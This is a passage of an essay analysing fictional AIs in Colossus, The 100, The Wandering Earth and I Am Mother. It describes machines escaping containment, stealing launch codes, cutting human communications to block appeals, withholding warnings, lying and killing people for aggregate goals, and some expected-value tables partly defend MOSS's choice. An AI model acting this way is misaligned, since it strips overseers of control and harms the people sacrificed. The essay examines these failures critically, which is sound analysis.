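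Neither instruction covers ending famine, pursuing knowledge or taking over Crete. Some of these projects might help Colossus prevent war, since hungry countries may fight each other. But it presents them as benefits of its rule, not as ways of preventing war, so it seems to be giving itself a new job.

### A mind that appears overnight

The novel won praise as a thriller. Hachette Australia quotes the New York Times calling it "horrifying" and Publishers Weekly calling it "top-level suspense". Frame Rated's *Colossus*, a favourable review written long after the film, calls the film "seminal" and "prescient". That praise is fair for the irreversible handover, the missing switch and the way each threat makes the next demand easier to enforce. Jones and Sargent work these out step by step, but they spend much less time on how a missile computer becomes a ruler.

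The first shortcut is sudden awareness, as Colossus starts making requests and pursuing plans of its own almost as soon as its makers turn it on. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls it an AI "of the old school", emotionless and arrogant, unlike the neurotic HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The plot doesn't really depend on this awakening. A reader commenting on the Sci-fi Interfaces page suggests that Colossus need not be self-aware and could simply be maximising "no war", much as the machine in a well-known thought experiment maximises paperclips. Such a machine would still seek the link, the missiles and protection from sabotage, though it would be less likely to lecture people about pride.

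The link also turns two rival machines into one mind. Accounts of the film differ on how this happens: in USC's, Colossus destroys the Soviet machine, while in TCM's the two work together as a new supercomputer. In both, the merger goes smoothly, even though hostile governments built the machines to defend opposite sides. If the machines had bluffed, hidden things from each other or disagreed about whose cities to threaten, the humans might have been able to play one against the other.

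Sci-fi Interfaces complains that the film gives little evidence of Colossus's intelligence beyond Forbin's word and an automatic switch to a backup system, which any ordinary computer could manage. This matters because the argument that killing thousands will save millions rests on a forecast that Colossus, like VIKI, never lets anyone check. Colossus also discovers each plot in time to punish the plotters. Only Forbin deceives it, through his four private nights a week, and he gains very little.

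### Half the world's oxygen

Colossus ends the first novel by predicting that people will come to respect and even love it. Forbin answers "Never!" *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous critique from the University of Southern California's ICT, calls it a bit optimistic to expect love from a slave population, but finds some logic in the computer's other prediction, that people will defend it out of self-interest.

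Jones sided at least partly with Colossus on this. Dellinger (2019) summarises the two sequels in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*. Five years on, a group called the Sect worships the computer, although it runs cruel experiments to learn about human emotion. In one, an artist dies trying to save the Mona Lisa. The Sect's worship is no better evidence of good rule than Underhill's claim to be happy.

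Forbin and the resistance eventually strip Colossus of its memory, using instructions radioed from Mars. They then learn that Colossus had been preparing for an attack from Mars, and that they have left the Earth defenceless. The Martians arrive and demand half the world's oxygen to shield them from radiation. Forbin protests that a quarter of the world's people would die.

His allies reactivate Colossus, which controls enough nuclear weapons to make the Martians back down. Colossus decides to let them take the oxygen because it has calculated that the Sun will one day expand and swallow the Earth but not Mars, and that humanity will then need Mars as a refuge.

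This is a purer aggregate goal than preventing war. Colossus is willing to let a quarter of the people now alive suffocate so that the species will have somewhere to go in several billion years. Even if the astronomy is right, a danger so far off doesn't require anyone to hand over the oxygen now. Forbin dies destroying the collecting machine. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a slower way of supplying Mars that leaves life on Earth undisturbed.

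## Logan's Run and The 100: a computer decides there are too many people

Colossus promises to end overpopulation but never says how, while two other stories describe specific methods. In *Logan's Run*, a 1967 novel by William F. Nolan and George Clayton Johnson that Michael Anderson adapted into a 1976 film, everyone dies at a fixed age. In the television series *The 100* (2014–2020), a computer told to make life better decides that the Earth has too many people and starts a nuclear war.

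### Death at 21, then at 30

The novel takes place in 2116, when nobody may live past 21. Everyone has a crystal in the palm of the right hand that changes colour every seven years. On their last day it blinks red and black, and they report to a Sleepshop, where a pleasant gas kills them. Those who refuse become Runners, and officers called Sandmen, including Logan, hunt them down. The age limit goes back to the Little War, a revolt by the young when over three-quarters of the world's population was under 21. A computer beneath Crazy Horse Mountain now controls the world's infrastructure and is beginning to fail.

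The film moves the story to 2274 and a single domed city, sealed off from a world that its residents believe is poisonous. A computer runs the city, machines do the work, and people live for pleasure until they are 30. They then take part in Carrousel, a public ceremony that destroys their bodies. The residents accept this because they wrongly believe the ceremony gives people a chance of being "renewed", or reborn. The screenwriter, David Zelag Goodman, raised the age limit from 21 so that the producers could consider more actors, not to reflect how many people the domes can hold.

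The computer orders Logan to find and destroy Sanctuary, the refuge where 1,056 missing Runners have supposedly gone. It makes his crystal flash four years early and doesn't answer when he asks whether he will get the years back. He escapes with a woman called Jessica and finds that the air outside is safe to breathe. They meet an old man living in the ruins of Washington. Sanctuary does not exist, and the Runners have been frozen by a robot near the edge of the city whose job was to freeze seafood for the residents.

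### The arithmetic of a full city

Suppose a sealed city has one million places, all of them full, and its population is in a steady state, which means that births equal deaths every year. If everyone dies at exactly 30, then everyone alive today was born in the last 30 years, so the population equals 30 years' worth of births. The same reasoning works for any age:

places = births per year × length of life

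With a million places and a life of 30 years, the city can have 1,000,000 ÷ 30 = 33,333 births a year. If people live to 80, it can have 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 12,500. (In a real city people die at different ages, but the formula still works if "length of life" means the average.)

| Everyone dies at | Births a year | Residents under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 47,619 | 857,000 |
| 30 | 33,333 | 600,000 |
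| 80 | 12,500 | 225,000 |

Limited space therefore caps the birth rate multiplied by the average lifespan, but neither one separately. Fewer births would keep the city within its limit just as well as early deaths do.

Long lives wouldn't require smaller families in the long run. Whether people die at 30 or 80, each woman needs to have about two children for her generation to replace itself. If both cities had a million residents, the long-lived city would have smaller generations. It would also have 775,000 adults to look after 225,000 children, while the film's city would have 400,000 adults and 600,000 children.

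If a city's population is fixed at a million, earlier deaths make room for more births. Over a century, 3.3 million people would be born if everyone died at 30, but only 1.25 million if everyone lived to 80. A machine designed to maximise the number of people who ever live would therefore choose the age limit, and would choose 21 over 30. If its goal was to maximise the total number of years lived, the age limit would make no difference, because the city would contain a million years of human life in every calendar year either way. But a resident who dies at 30 loses fifty years, while people who are never born do not exist to lose anything.

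Moving from early deaths to fewer births is hard once the city is full. If the computer abolished Carrousel tomorrow, nobody would die of old age for 50 years, and every birth in that time would put the city over its population limit. If it banned births for those 50 years, the youngest residents would be 50 by the end and the city would die out. Instead, it could raise the age limit by six months every year and halve the number of births, which would keep the population at one million. After 60 years, when the smaller generations began to reach the age limit, it would have to halve births again. The age limit would reach 80 after 100 years.

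### What Carrousel hides

The city evidently controls births, though the film's opening caption describes early death as the "one catch" in a life of pleasure, as if the city couldn't stay in balance without it. Residents have sex without having families, and it is news to Logan and Jessica that the old man grew up with a mother and father. For a population of fixed size, whoever decides how many babies the city produces also decides how long everyone can live. The residents have little reason to ask about this, because they expect to be reborn and so don't think they are giving up their lives to make room.

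The hunt for Runners suggests that overcrowding isn't the computer's real concern. A Runner who leaves the city frees as much room, food and air as one who dies, so if the computer cared only about capacity, it could open the gates. But a single Runner who came back with news of fresh air and an old man could end people's belief in Carrousel, which gives the computer a reason to keep the gates shut.

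Other writers gave up births instead. Theme Ontology's *human overpopulation*, a catalogue of stories on the subject, lists two films from the same decade in which governments limit births: *The Last Child* (1971), with one child per family, and *ZPG* (1972), with none. In an episode of the later series *Love, Death & Robots*, people have stopped ageing and have accepted a ban on children in return. This is the extreme case of the formula, because if nobody ever dies, a full city has no room for any births at all. On the planet Gideon in *Star Trek*, people live for a very long time and refuse to use contraceptives, and the result is terrible overcrowding. (Places can also be scarce at the door, as they are in the underground cities of *The Wandering Earth*.)

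### A.L.I.E. and the root problem

In *The 100*, the scientist Becca Franko asks A.L.I.E., an AI she has built, to state its core command, which is "to make life better". When Becca asks how, A.L.I.E. says it would fix the root problem, which is "too many people", and Becca locks it away.

In May 2052, a man called Chris accidentally lets A.L.I.E. out. According to the series' fan wiki on Fandom, she breaks through her encryption and gets past a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. She then steals launch codes and fires missiles from several countries, including 27 from China at the United States. She plans to kill 6.5 billion people, but the war kills almost 11 billion. The survivors on a group of space stations believe that China struck first, and none of them learns the truth for 97 years.

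The television writers invented A.L.I.E., the computer that decides there are too many people. It does not appear in Kass Morgan's novels, on which the series is loosely based. The novels are also set after a catastrophe, which the people from space call the Cataclysm and the people on the ground call the Forsakening.

Becca handles the problem better than Colossus's makers, because she asks her machine what it would do before giving it any power and takes the answer seriously. Her mistake is to keep A.L.I.E. running where someone can release her. Being locked up also teaches A.L.I.E. to keep quiet. Nearly a century later, she knows that failing nuclear power stations will soon make the Earth uninhabitable again, but she doesn't tell anyone. She explains that the last time she warned Becca of a threat to human survival, Becca locked her away and started work on a replacement.

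### From Malthus to *The Population Bomb*

A.L.I.E.'s belief that there are too many people has a long history. The English economist Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would inevitably outgrow the food supply, and that producing more food would only prolong the cycle of famine and poverty. New crops and farming methods in the nineteenth century put his forecast in doubt, as Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* recounts.

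The fear of overpopulation returned in the middle of the twentieth century. Gizmodo's *Has Humanity's Explosion Become a Population Bomb?* describes the revival, including *Famine 1975!*, a late-1960s book in which William and Paul Paddock advised the United States to triage hungry countries. It would send food aid to some, withhold it from those that could manage without it, and abandon the "can't-be-saved nations."

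*Logan's Run* came out one year before the most famous of these books, *The Population Bomb* (1968) by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich's book opened with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* quotes his forecast that by 1985 enough people would have died to reduce the population to "some acceptable level, like 1.5 billion people".

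The behavioural scientist John B. Calhoun seemed to offer experimental evidence that crowding itself was dangerous. He put mice in warm enclosures with plenty of food and let them breed. According to Gizmodo, the mice turned to violence and cannibalism as the enclosures filled up, some stopped mating, and eventually they lost the ability to socialise. Calhoun called this the "behavioral sink". Because the mice had enough food, the experiments provide no evidence about famine. They are also weak evidence about people, who can build upwards, move away or decide to have fewer children. Calhoun thought overpopulation would destroy society, but he never recommended population control. He spent much of his later life promoting space colonies.

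### What happened to the forecasts

Ehrlich died in March 2026, when the world had 8.3 billion people, up from 3.5 billion in 1968. Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), reports that the death rate, which he had expected to rise substantially, fell from 12 per thousand people in 1968 to 8 per thousand in 2023. It also says the average person now has over a third more calories a day than in the 1960s.

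Farmers doubled crop yields in the 1970s and 1980s with irrigation, fertiliser, pesticides and new varieties of wheat and other staples. The economist Amartya Sen changed many people's view of famine by arguing that it happens when people lose their access to food, for instance because they can't afford it, and not simply because the population has outgrown the supply. Gizmodo notes that many demographers have since disputed his analysis.

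Ehrlich wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". His admirers therefore can't defend his forecast by saying it failed because people acted on the warning, though that is a fair defence of many failed forecasts.

People also had smaller families. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports that the world's fertility rate fell from 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.24 now. Meanwhile, average life expectancy rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023, whereas Logan's city cuts lives short. By 2026, populations had peaked in 64 countries and territories, and Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* attributes the declines to falling birth rates rather than war or famine.

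The UN's latest projection (2024) has the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The steady-state formula gives a rough check on this. Births reached a record 146 million in 2012. If they had stayed at that level and everyone lived 73 years, the population would have levelled off at about 10.7 billion.

Budget cuts have delayed the UN's 2026 revision of its population projection until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, which predicts that the new version will show an earlier peak. A paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick also puts the peak earlier, in 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, another account of the paper,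 gives their expected peak as about 9 billion people.

These forecasts could be wrong too, but the UN has a good record. In 1984, when the world had fewer than 5 billion people, it predicted when the population would reach 8 billion and was right to within a few months.

### Where A.L.I.E. goes wrong

A.L.I.E. is ordered to make life better, decides that the problem is too many people, and chooses to kill 6.5 billion of them. One way to find the main fault is to correct the order, the diagnosis and the remedy one at a time, and see whether the other two could still lead to disaster.

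Her diagnosis has some basis. Almost 11 billion people die in her war of 2052, so her planet is more crowded than the real one is likely to be. The IMF projects between 8.9 billion and a little over 10 billion people for 2050. Even so, experts in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* say the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under ideal conditions but not under present ones. But the number of people is only part of the problem. Frank Swiaczny, of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, told the paper that the richest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of all resource use and the poorer half for less than a tenth. On those figures, killing the poorer half would cut resource use by less than 10 per cent.

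The killing might also be only a temporary solution. If A.L.I.E.'s plan had worked, it would have left roughly 4.5 billion people, about as many as there were in 1980, and the real population has nearly doubled since then. Unless the massacre also changes how many children people have or how long they live, the population will grow back and A.L.I.E. will have to kill people again.

Better demography might therefore have stopped this war. But A.L.I.E. would still have been looking for a root problem. People also start wars, spread diseases and pollute rivers, and killing enough of them would reduce all three.

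The order is badly stated because it doesn't specify whose life A.L.I.E. should make better. Like the school that raised its average by expelling its weakest pupil, she could improve the average life by killing the people with the worst ones. But her war fails under almost any reading of the order, because it leaves the survivors with radiation and ruins. She also kills some 4.5 billion more people than she intended, though a more accurate forecast would still have left 6.5 billion dead.

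Becca could have told A.L.I.E. to make life better for everyone now alive. That would have ruled out the massacre, but not the use of force. When the power stations begin to fail, A.L.I.E. tries to force everyone who is left into the City of Light, a virtual world, because she believes it is their only chance of survival.

As with VIKI, limiting the means A.L.I.E. could use would have prevented the massacre, even with the same vague order and wrong diagnosis. But the limit would need to cover more than killing. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that he supported coercive sterilisation in India, aided by American helicopters and surgical instruments. A machine forbidden only to kill could have adopted that plan. If A.L.I.E. had been required to let people refuse, she could have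 offered them better contraceptives, crops and schools, but she could not have bombed or forcibly sterilised them.

Becca comes to a similar conclusion. In the episode "Perverse Instantiation", she apologises to A.L.I.E. for never teaching her that how you reach a goal matters too. The title is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for fulfilling a goal in a way that defeats the intentions of whoever set it.

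### A warning about means

A.L.I.E.'s plot is poor as a story about population. It works better as a warning about giving a machine a goal without limiting its methods, because it shows why the machine might choose the worst method even when a harmless one exists. Family size took about 75 years to fall from five children to just over two, and the population more than tripled in the meantime, while missiles take less than an hour. A machine that hasn't been told the method matters has an instrumental reason to choose the faster one.

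The warning also still applies even though A.L.I.E.'s premise that there are too many people is wrong. In 1968 a respected scientist believed that the world had far too many people, and many readers agreed with him. A machine built that year could have learned this belief from a bestseller, and its makers might not have noticed the mistake because they might have believed it too.

The harm such a mistake does depends on what the person or machine making it is able and allowed to do. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. They became cheaper, and he posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. China's government, which also feared overpopulation, had the power to limit families to one child and used it for decades. A.L.I.E. had the launch codes, and her core command contained no rule against using them.

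## The Wandering Earth: civilisation saved at the cost of the living

*The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), two Chinese films by Guo Fan (credited in English as Frant Gwo), are set in a world that can shelter only half its people. This shortage is real, whereas A.L.I.E. was wrong that people had to die because the planet was full. A computer called MOSS, also known as 550W, is prepared to sacrifice the sheltered half as well so that human civilisation can start again elsewhere.

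The Sun is swelling and will swallow the Earth within a century. The United Earth Government builds 10,000 huge engines to push the planet out of the solar system and towards Alpha Centauri, a journey of 2,500 years. The surface will freeze on the way, so people need to live in underground cities.

Most people who get a place win it in a lottery, and those left outside die. According to Wang's *Governing Survival, Managing Excess* (2026), the first film barely explains the selection, but the prequel shows the government choosing the lottery while China's delegates protest that it betrays the purpose of the project. The prequel also shows that if the pilot Liu Peiqiang gets a post on the new space station, his young son and one guardian can enter without going through the lottery.

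Humans accept letting some people die so that humanity can survive well before MOSS does. They save half of humanity because they believe they can't save everyone, and unlike VIKI, they don't attack people who would otherwise have been safe. The lottery at least gives most people the same chance.

### MOSS gives up the Earth

Seventeen years into the voyage, the Earth swings past Jupiter to pick up speed. A surge in Jupiter's gravity sets off earthquakes that disable many of the engines, which puts the two planets on course to collide. MOSS, the AI that runs the space station, declares the project a failure and begins the Helios plan, under which the station will leave with human embryos, seeds, DNA maps and digital archives to rebuild civilisation on another planet.

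Peiqiang breaks out of the hibernation MOSS has forced on him. The station's automatic defences kill Makarov, a Russian cosmonaut who tries to help him. MOSS blocks Peiqiang's attempts to stop the evacuation and cuts his link to the government so that he can't appeal.

On Earth, rescue teams restart most of the engines, but they are too weak to change the planet's course. Peiqiang's son, Liu Qi, suggests igniting the mixed gases between the planets so that the blast pushes the Earth away. The jet from one engine doesn't reach far enough to ignite them, so Peiqiang disables MOSS with a fire and flies the station into the jet. He dies, but the blast pushes the Earth to safety.

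In the introduction to *The Wandering Earth*, an essay collection edited by Liu and Rofel (2020), Petrus Liu calls MOSS a rogue system with a secret agenda. Wang describes Helios as an evacuation protocol, which fits the plot better, since somebody must have put the embryos and archives on board before the disaster. MOSS seems to be carrying out a backup plan, though that doesn't explain why it has to stop Peiqiang from talking to the government.

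### A small safe rescue or a large unlikely one

The station can't serve both plans, because Peiqiang's plan destroys it. Suppose 4 billion of 8 billion people live underground. Suppose also that Helios has a 90 per cent chance of restarting civilisation and Peiqiang's plan has a 10 per cent chance of saving the Earth.

If only people now alive count, Helios saves almost nobody, while Peiqiang's plan saves an expected 400 million lives. Counting each embryo as a person hardly changes this. Even a million embryos would add only 900,000 expected lives to Helios, and Peiqiang's plan would save more than that in expectation if its chance of success were about 1 in 4,400.

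If the goal is the survival of civilisation, Helios is the better choice by 90 per cent to 10, but that calculation leaves out the 4 billion people.

Most people probably care about both. Let V be the value of civilisation's survival, measured in present lives and counted separately from the lives of the people on Earth. Helios has a chance q of securing V. Peiqiang's plan has a chance p of securing V and also saving N people. Helios is the better choice if

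q × V > p × (V + N), which means V > p × N ÷ (q − p)

The formula works only if q is larger than p. If the two plans are equally likely to work, Peiqiang's is always better, because it saves the people too. With 4 billion people on Earth, V has to be larger than these figures for MOSS to be right:

| Chance of saving the Earth | If Helios has a 90% chance | If Helios has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
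| 1% | 45 million lives | 82 million lives |
| 10% | 500 million lives | 1 billion lives |
| 50% | 5 billion lives | MOSS is never right |

MOSS's choice is therefore not absurd. Someone who considers all the generations that might follow could easily value civilisation's survival above 5 billion lives. But the choice makes sense only if Helios is much more likely to succeed than any attempt to save the Earth, and MOSS's estimates of both chances are doubtful.

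MOSS starts Helios before anyone has suggested the explosion, so its low estimate of the Earth's chances can cover only the plans it knows about. It then puts the crew to sleep and cuts communications, which makes it harder for people to find a better plan. If MOSS could have delayed the station's departure safely, it should have waited and asked for ideas. The happy ending doesn't prove MOSS wrong, though, because a plan with a 1 per cent chance sometimes works.

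Helios may also be far less safe than it looks. The station would have to keep its cargo alive until it found a suitable planet. Somebody would then have to raise the children, a problem the film *I Am Mother* takes up.

When Peiqiang reaches the government, it hesitates and then approves his plan, calling it a choice of "hope". The officials who make this decision would die under Helios, while the future generations who would lose everything if the gamble failed have no say. This is probably the best argument for leaving the decision to a machine, although the billions of people MOSS was abandoning had no say either.

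### Liu Cixin's story without MOSS

The films are loosely based on Liu Cixin's 2000 novella. The novella has the engines, the underground cities and the long voyage, but not MOSS, and it covers Jupiter in only a few paragraphs.

In Liu Cixin's original novella, people are already divided between a faction that wants to leave in starships and one that wants to move the planet. A teacher shows her class a sealed glass sphere containing a shrimp, some coral and algae, and argues that a starship would be too small to sustain an ecosystem. If she is right, a space station is also a poor place to preserve civilisation, and MOSS's supposedly safe option is risky.

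The novella's worst killing also follows from a forecast. Rebels become convinced that the Sun has not changed in four centuries and that the government has ruined the Earth for nothing. They defeat its last 5,000 defenders, remove the batteries from their heated suits and leave them to freeze. Hours later the Sun explodes. The rebels killed as confidently as MOSS did, but they trusted a forecast that the Earth was safe where it was, which is the opposite of the mistake MOSS may have made.

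The novella has no hero like Peiqiang. As Petrus Liu recounts, its narrator has no name and considers himself unimportant, while his astronaut father leaves home for two months to live with the boy's teacher. The mother shows no emotion, and the family soon forgets the episode. The films replace this family with one whose members die for each other. This makes MOSS easier to dislike, because the audience sees a father trying to save his son, while the civilisation MOSS tries to save is a cargo of embryos and files.

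### The best option for one family

The prequel, set between 2044 and 2058, shows 550W making a smaller decision of the same kind. When Peiqiang applies for the space station post, the computer interviews him and forbids him to use metaphors or rhetorical questions. He says he wants his wife, Han Duoduo, and their son to survive. The computer replies that his "best option" is to give the guardian's place to his father-in-law, because Duoduo has cancer and will die in 84.3 days. Peiqiang tries to throw a chair at the people watching through the glass, but it is bolted to the floor.

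In *The Disaster Empire in The Wandering Earth 2* (2025), Zhu explains that the computer is maximising the family's combined lifespan. Duoduo later suggests the same arrangement herself, saying that a place would be wasted on her. Zhu objects that her love makes a cold calculation look noble. Zhu sees the same thing in a later scene where 300 astronauts, all over fifty, go to the Moon to set off nuclear weapons by hand.

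Zhu is right that the numbers are the same whoever does the sums. But Duoduo is giving up her own place, whereas the computer tells her husband to give it up for her. The billions on Earth have no such choice when MOSS starts Helios. The astronauts' case is less clear, because their commander asks for volunteers in front of their colleagues, which makes it hard to refuse.

### "To destroy you"

In the prequel, the plan to move the Earth competes with the Digital Life Project, which would save people by uploading their minds. The government bans the project, and its supporters attack the base of a space elevator. Tu Hengyu, a computer engineer, secretly uploads a recording of his dead daughter, Yaya, to 550W so that she can live for longer than two minutes at a time. The Moon's engines then explode, and the Moon begins to fall towards the Earth. Tu drowns while trying to restart the network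 that coordinates the Earth's engines. Digital copies of him and Yaya restart it, so the plan to move the Earth survives because of the banned project.

In a mid-credits scene, the computer, now calling itself MOSS, tells Tu's copy that it had a part in all these crises, and in others still to come. A user review on Peliplat, *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, quotes it as saying, "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you."

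The reviewer takes this as a threat. In this reading, MOSS has concluded that digital life is more likely to succeed than moving the planet, so it must kill everyone and stop the voyage. The prequel also shows an old man leading an uprising against MOSS in the future. But computers of the 550 series built 5,321 of the Earth's engines in 14 years, and a machine that wanted to stop the voyage could have built fewer. Zhu also says 550W helps Tu's copy restart the network.

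Perhaps MOSS is testing people, or forcing them to unite. In the same speech it mentions humanity's "obsessions", which Zhu interprets as the self-interest and fear of others that the disasters help people overcome. This reading partly fits the plot, in which countries that had been abandoning the project hand over their nuclear weapons to blow up the falling Moon. But it does not easily explain why a machine that wants to unite people would tell one of them that it has to destroy them.

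In a more generous version, MOSS is a benefactor. If people are more likely to kill each other without a common enemy, MOSS might keep creating outside threats so that humanity survives for 2,500 years. Even the solar crisis might be faked. When Peiqiang asks his instructor whether it is real, the instructor replies that it must be, or there would be no reason for all the fighting.

This method would be very risky over a long voyage. Suppose MOSS stages one crisis in each of the hundred generations, and each crisis has a 1 per cent chance of getting out of control and killing everyone. Humanity would then have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of surviving them all. To justify that risk, MOSS would need to know that people left in peace would do worse, and as with Colossus, nobody can check whether they would.

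The line about destroying people makes most sense if MOSS distinguishes civilisation from the people who belong to it. It could then let their bodies die and keep their minds and records in a computer, much as Helios would have kept embryos and archives. It may have learned this distinction from its makers. Ma Zhao, who led the team that built 550W, tells Tu before he drowns that without human civilisation there is no meaning. He presumably thinks that saving civilisation means saving people, but a machine could take his words literally. This reading doesn't explain everything, since a machine with this aim would still have little reason to help move the Earth.

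If the future crises on MOSS's list include the one at Jupiter, its decision in the first film looks much worse, because MOSS would have helped create the emergency it used to justify leaving 4 billion people behind.

### Unity, the state and the machine

Chinese state media praised the first film for showing people saving the world together, without a superhero. Zhu reports that the prequel drew similar praise for putting the people first. According to Petrus Liu, American reviewers mostly saw the first film as escapist entertainment with familiar Hollywood ingredients. In the same collection, the independent scholar Zeng Lu reads the film's success as a sign that the Chinese public wants its country to lead in a global crisis.

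The disagreement doesn't closely follow the language critics write in. Zhu and Wang, who write about the films in English, know the Chinese background well and are much more suspicious of the unity on screen. Zhu calls the prequel's world a "disaster empire", in which a constant threat lets the government control everything and sacrifice people's lives. Wang argues that the government relies on acts it has forbidden, such as Peiqiang's mutiny, and honours them only once they have worked.

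Jenco (2024), in *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview?*, describes a discussion of the prequel at the British Film Institute. The Chinese speakers caught the jokes about Shanghai property, and the Americans laughed at the portrayal of Americans who won't do the obvious right thing. Jenco concludes that unity in the film means accepting a plan that virtuous leaders already know to be right.

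The most important of these leaders is Zhou Zhezhi, China's representative in the world government. Near the end of the prequel, he orders the engines to fire even though the team restarting the network seems to be dead and engines firing out of step could tear the Earth apart. He says he is sure "our people" will succeed, and they do. The Peliplat reviewer found his confidence embarrassing.

Zhou and MOSS both stake billions of lives on a belief about the future that nobody else can check. The films reward Zhou for his faith in people and punish MOSS for lacking it, but they never show why Zhou's belief was justified at the time. Zhou does have some right to decide, because he represents a government, and his plan is at least meant to save the people it puts at risk.

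Some viewers go beyond criticising state power and see MOSS as a kind of god, to which people hand over their work and their quarrels and which sends them trials. Petrus Liu cites Amir Khan's related argument that the first film treats every problem as solvable with one more invention. If MOSS arranged the crises, that undermines the official praise for human solidarity, because people united only when a machine frightened them into it.

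### The third film

Part one of *The Wandering Earth 3* is due in Chinese cinemas at the Spring Festival of 2027. China Film Report's announcement, *沈腾杨紫琼加盟流浪地球3定档2027春节档* (2026), lists Michelle Yeoh and Christoph Waltz as additions to the returning cast. Part two should follow in the summer of 2027 or at the Spring Festival of 2028, according to World Journal's *變胖了？馮小剛官宣參演「流浪地球3」*.

The film may support the reading of MOSS as a threat. An earlier World Journal report, *「流浪地球3」導演幽默慶祝劉德華殺青 定檔2027大年初一*, says digital life moves into the main plot, and quotes an unnamed crew member who calls Tu's story a new beginning in humanity's fight against AI.

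In his reported comments on the script, Guo leaves MOSS's motives open. He says in China Youth Daily's *郭帆说再不抓紧就成纪录片了* (2026) that he has worked on the script for two and a half years and is still revising it, because technology is moving so fast that many of its ideas are already out of date. In the headline, he jokes that the film will become a documentary if he doesn't hurry.

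## I Am Mother: humanity replaced by a better-raised one

In *I Am Mother* (2019), an Australian film by Grant Sputore, a robot called Mother brings up a child from a store of human embryos. MOSS would have carried a similar store away from Earth, but with nobody to bring up the children. Viewers learn only near the end that Mother caused the extinction she is reversing.

### 13,867 days

The opening titles set the film in a "Repopulation Facility" one day after an "Extinction Event". They list 63,000 human embryos and no human occupants, according to Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to I Am Mother*. Mother grows one embryo in an artificial womb and raises the girl, whom she calls Daughter. In the shooting script, Green's *I Am Mother* (2017), Daughter asks why there is only one of her, and Mother answers that mothers need time to learn.

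A later on-screen title gives the time since the extinction as 13,867 days. Few viewers will convert this to years, but Looper's *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* points out that it is almost 38 years, while the girl looks about half that age. She is nearly 17 in the script, which leaves about 21 years missing, so the baby in the first scenes must be a different child.

In one of the script's ethics lessons, Mother has Daughter imagine that she is a doctor with five dying patients who can be saved only with her own organs. Daughter says she would need to know whether they were good people, since she might be dying for murderers or thieves. Mother asks whether she still believes that every human has intrinsic value and an equal right to life. Daughter says she did last month, when they were studying Kant. The exchange is grimly funny on a second viewing, because Mother has already acted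 on the same doubt by wiping out humanity to replace it with people she raises to be better.

### The bullet and the jawbone

Mother has told Daughter that the world outside is contaminated. Then a woman with a gunshot wound but no contagion arrives at the airlock and says that robots like Mother hunt people. Mother changes her story, now saying that humans built the bunker in case they died out and that she follows different rules from the robots outside. She tells the woman that her "primary directive is to care for humanity", and that if Mother wanted the woman dead, she would only have to leave.

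Mother also claims that the bullet in the woman's hip came from the woman's own gun, so another human must have shot her. The woman asks Daughter whether she has compared the bullets herself. Daughter breaks into Mother's cabinet and finds that they don't match. She also finds the file of an earlier girl, who scored 58 per cent in an exam at age seven. The file is marked "Project aborted". Daughter, who has just passed her own exam with 93 per cent, searches the incinerator and pulls out a child's jawbone.

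She escapes with the woman, who has promised to take her to other survivors in a mine. But the woman has lied too. She left the mine years ago and lives alone in a shipping container.

When Daughter goes back for her newborn brother, Mother reveals that she is a single AI that controls all the robots, and that she started the extinction because she had become convinced that humanity would destroy itself. Refinery29 (2019) summarises this as a decision that humanity needed a "reset button". Daughter asks Mother to trust her to raise the children alone. Mother agrees and lets Daughter shoot the robot body. Mother then uses another body to visit the woman and tells her that she has survived this long only because she was useful.

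### Mother's argument

Mother's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity was going to destroy itself.
2. What matters is that humanity exists and is good, whoever its members are.
3. A machine can raise better people than the present ones.
4. So the machine may remove the present ones.

The film's only evidence for the first premise is Mother's word, and she has lied about the air, the bullet and the origin of the bunker.

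A little evidence supports the third premise. Daughter is brave and kind, and she risks her life for a stranger and then for her brother. But she is the third child, and Mother burned the second. A method that discards its failures will seem to produce good people even if the upbringing makes no difference. If one child in three passed, raising all 63,000 embryos would mean killing 42,000 children. Mother could have tried raising a few children before she killed everybody else, when a bad result might still have changed her mind.

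The exam may not measure goodness, either. In the script it tests physical fitness and the freezing and thawing of embryos, and includes a questionnaire with items such as "I have a good appetite". Daughter gets her 93 per cent while lying to Mother about what the woman has told her. Mother may have wanted to see whether Daughter would protect a stranger, or she may only have been looking for a healthy person who could run the laboratory.

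Philosophy Talk's *Monstrous Technologies?* asks whether Mother is an ideal parent, or even a good one. Mother tells Daughter that the exam tests Mother's competence more than Daughter's, but Mother kills a child who fails. A discussion on the Emerging Scholars Blog (2019) observes that human parents and their children live with the parents' mistakes, whereas Mother "just starts over".

Even if the first and third premises are true, Mother has no obvious need to kill anyone. If people were about to destroy themselves, she could have locked the bunker and waited, since the embryos evidently survive for decades in storage. Killing people would help only if they were otherwise going to ruin the planet while destroying themselves, find the bunker, or corrupt the new children. Any of these is possible, but the film doesn't mention them.

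The second premise is the weakest, and it makes the gaps in the others dangerous. If it doesn't matter who the members of humanity are, killing the present ones is no loss as long as others replace them. Even a slight improvement in the new humanity's prospects would then justify killing them.

### Can a new person make up for a lost one?

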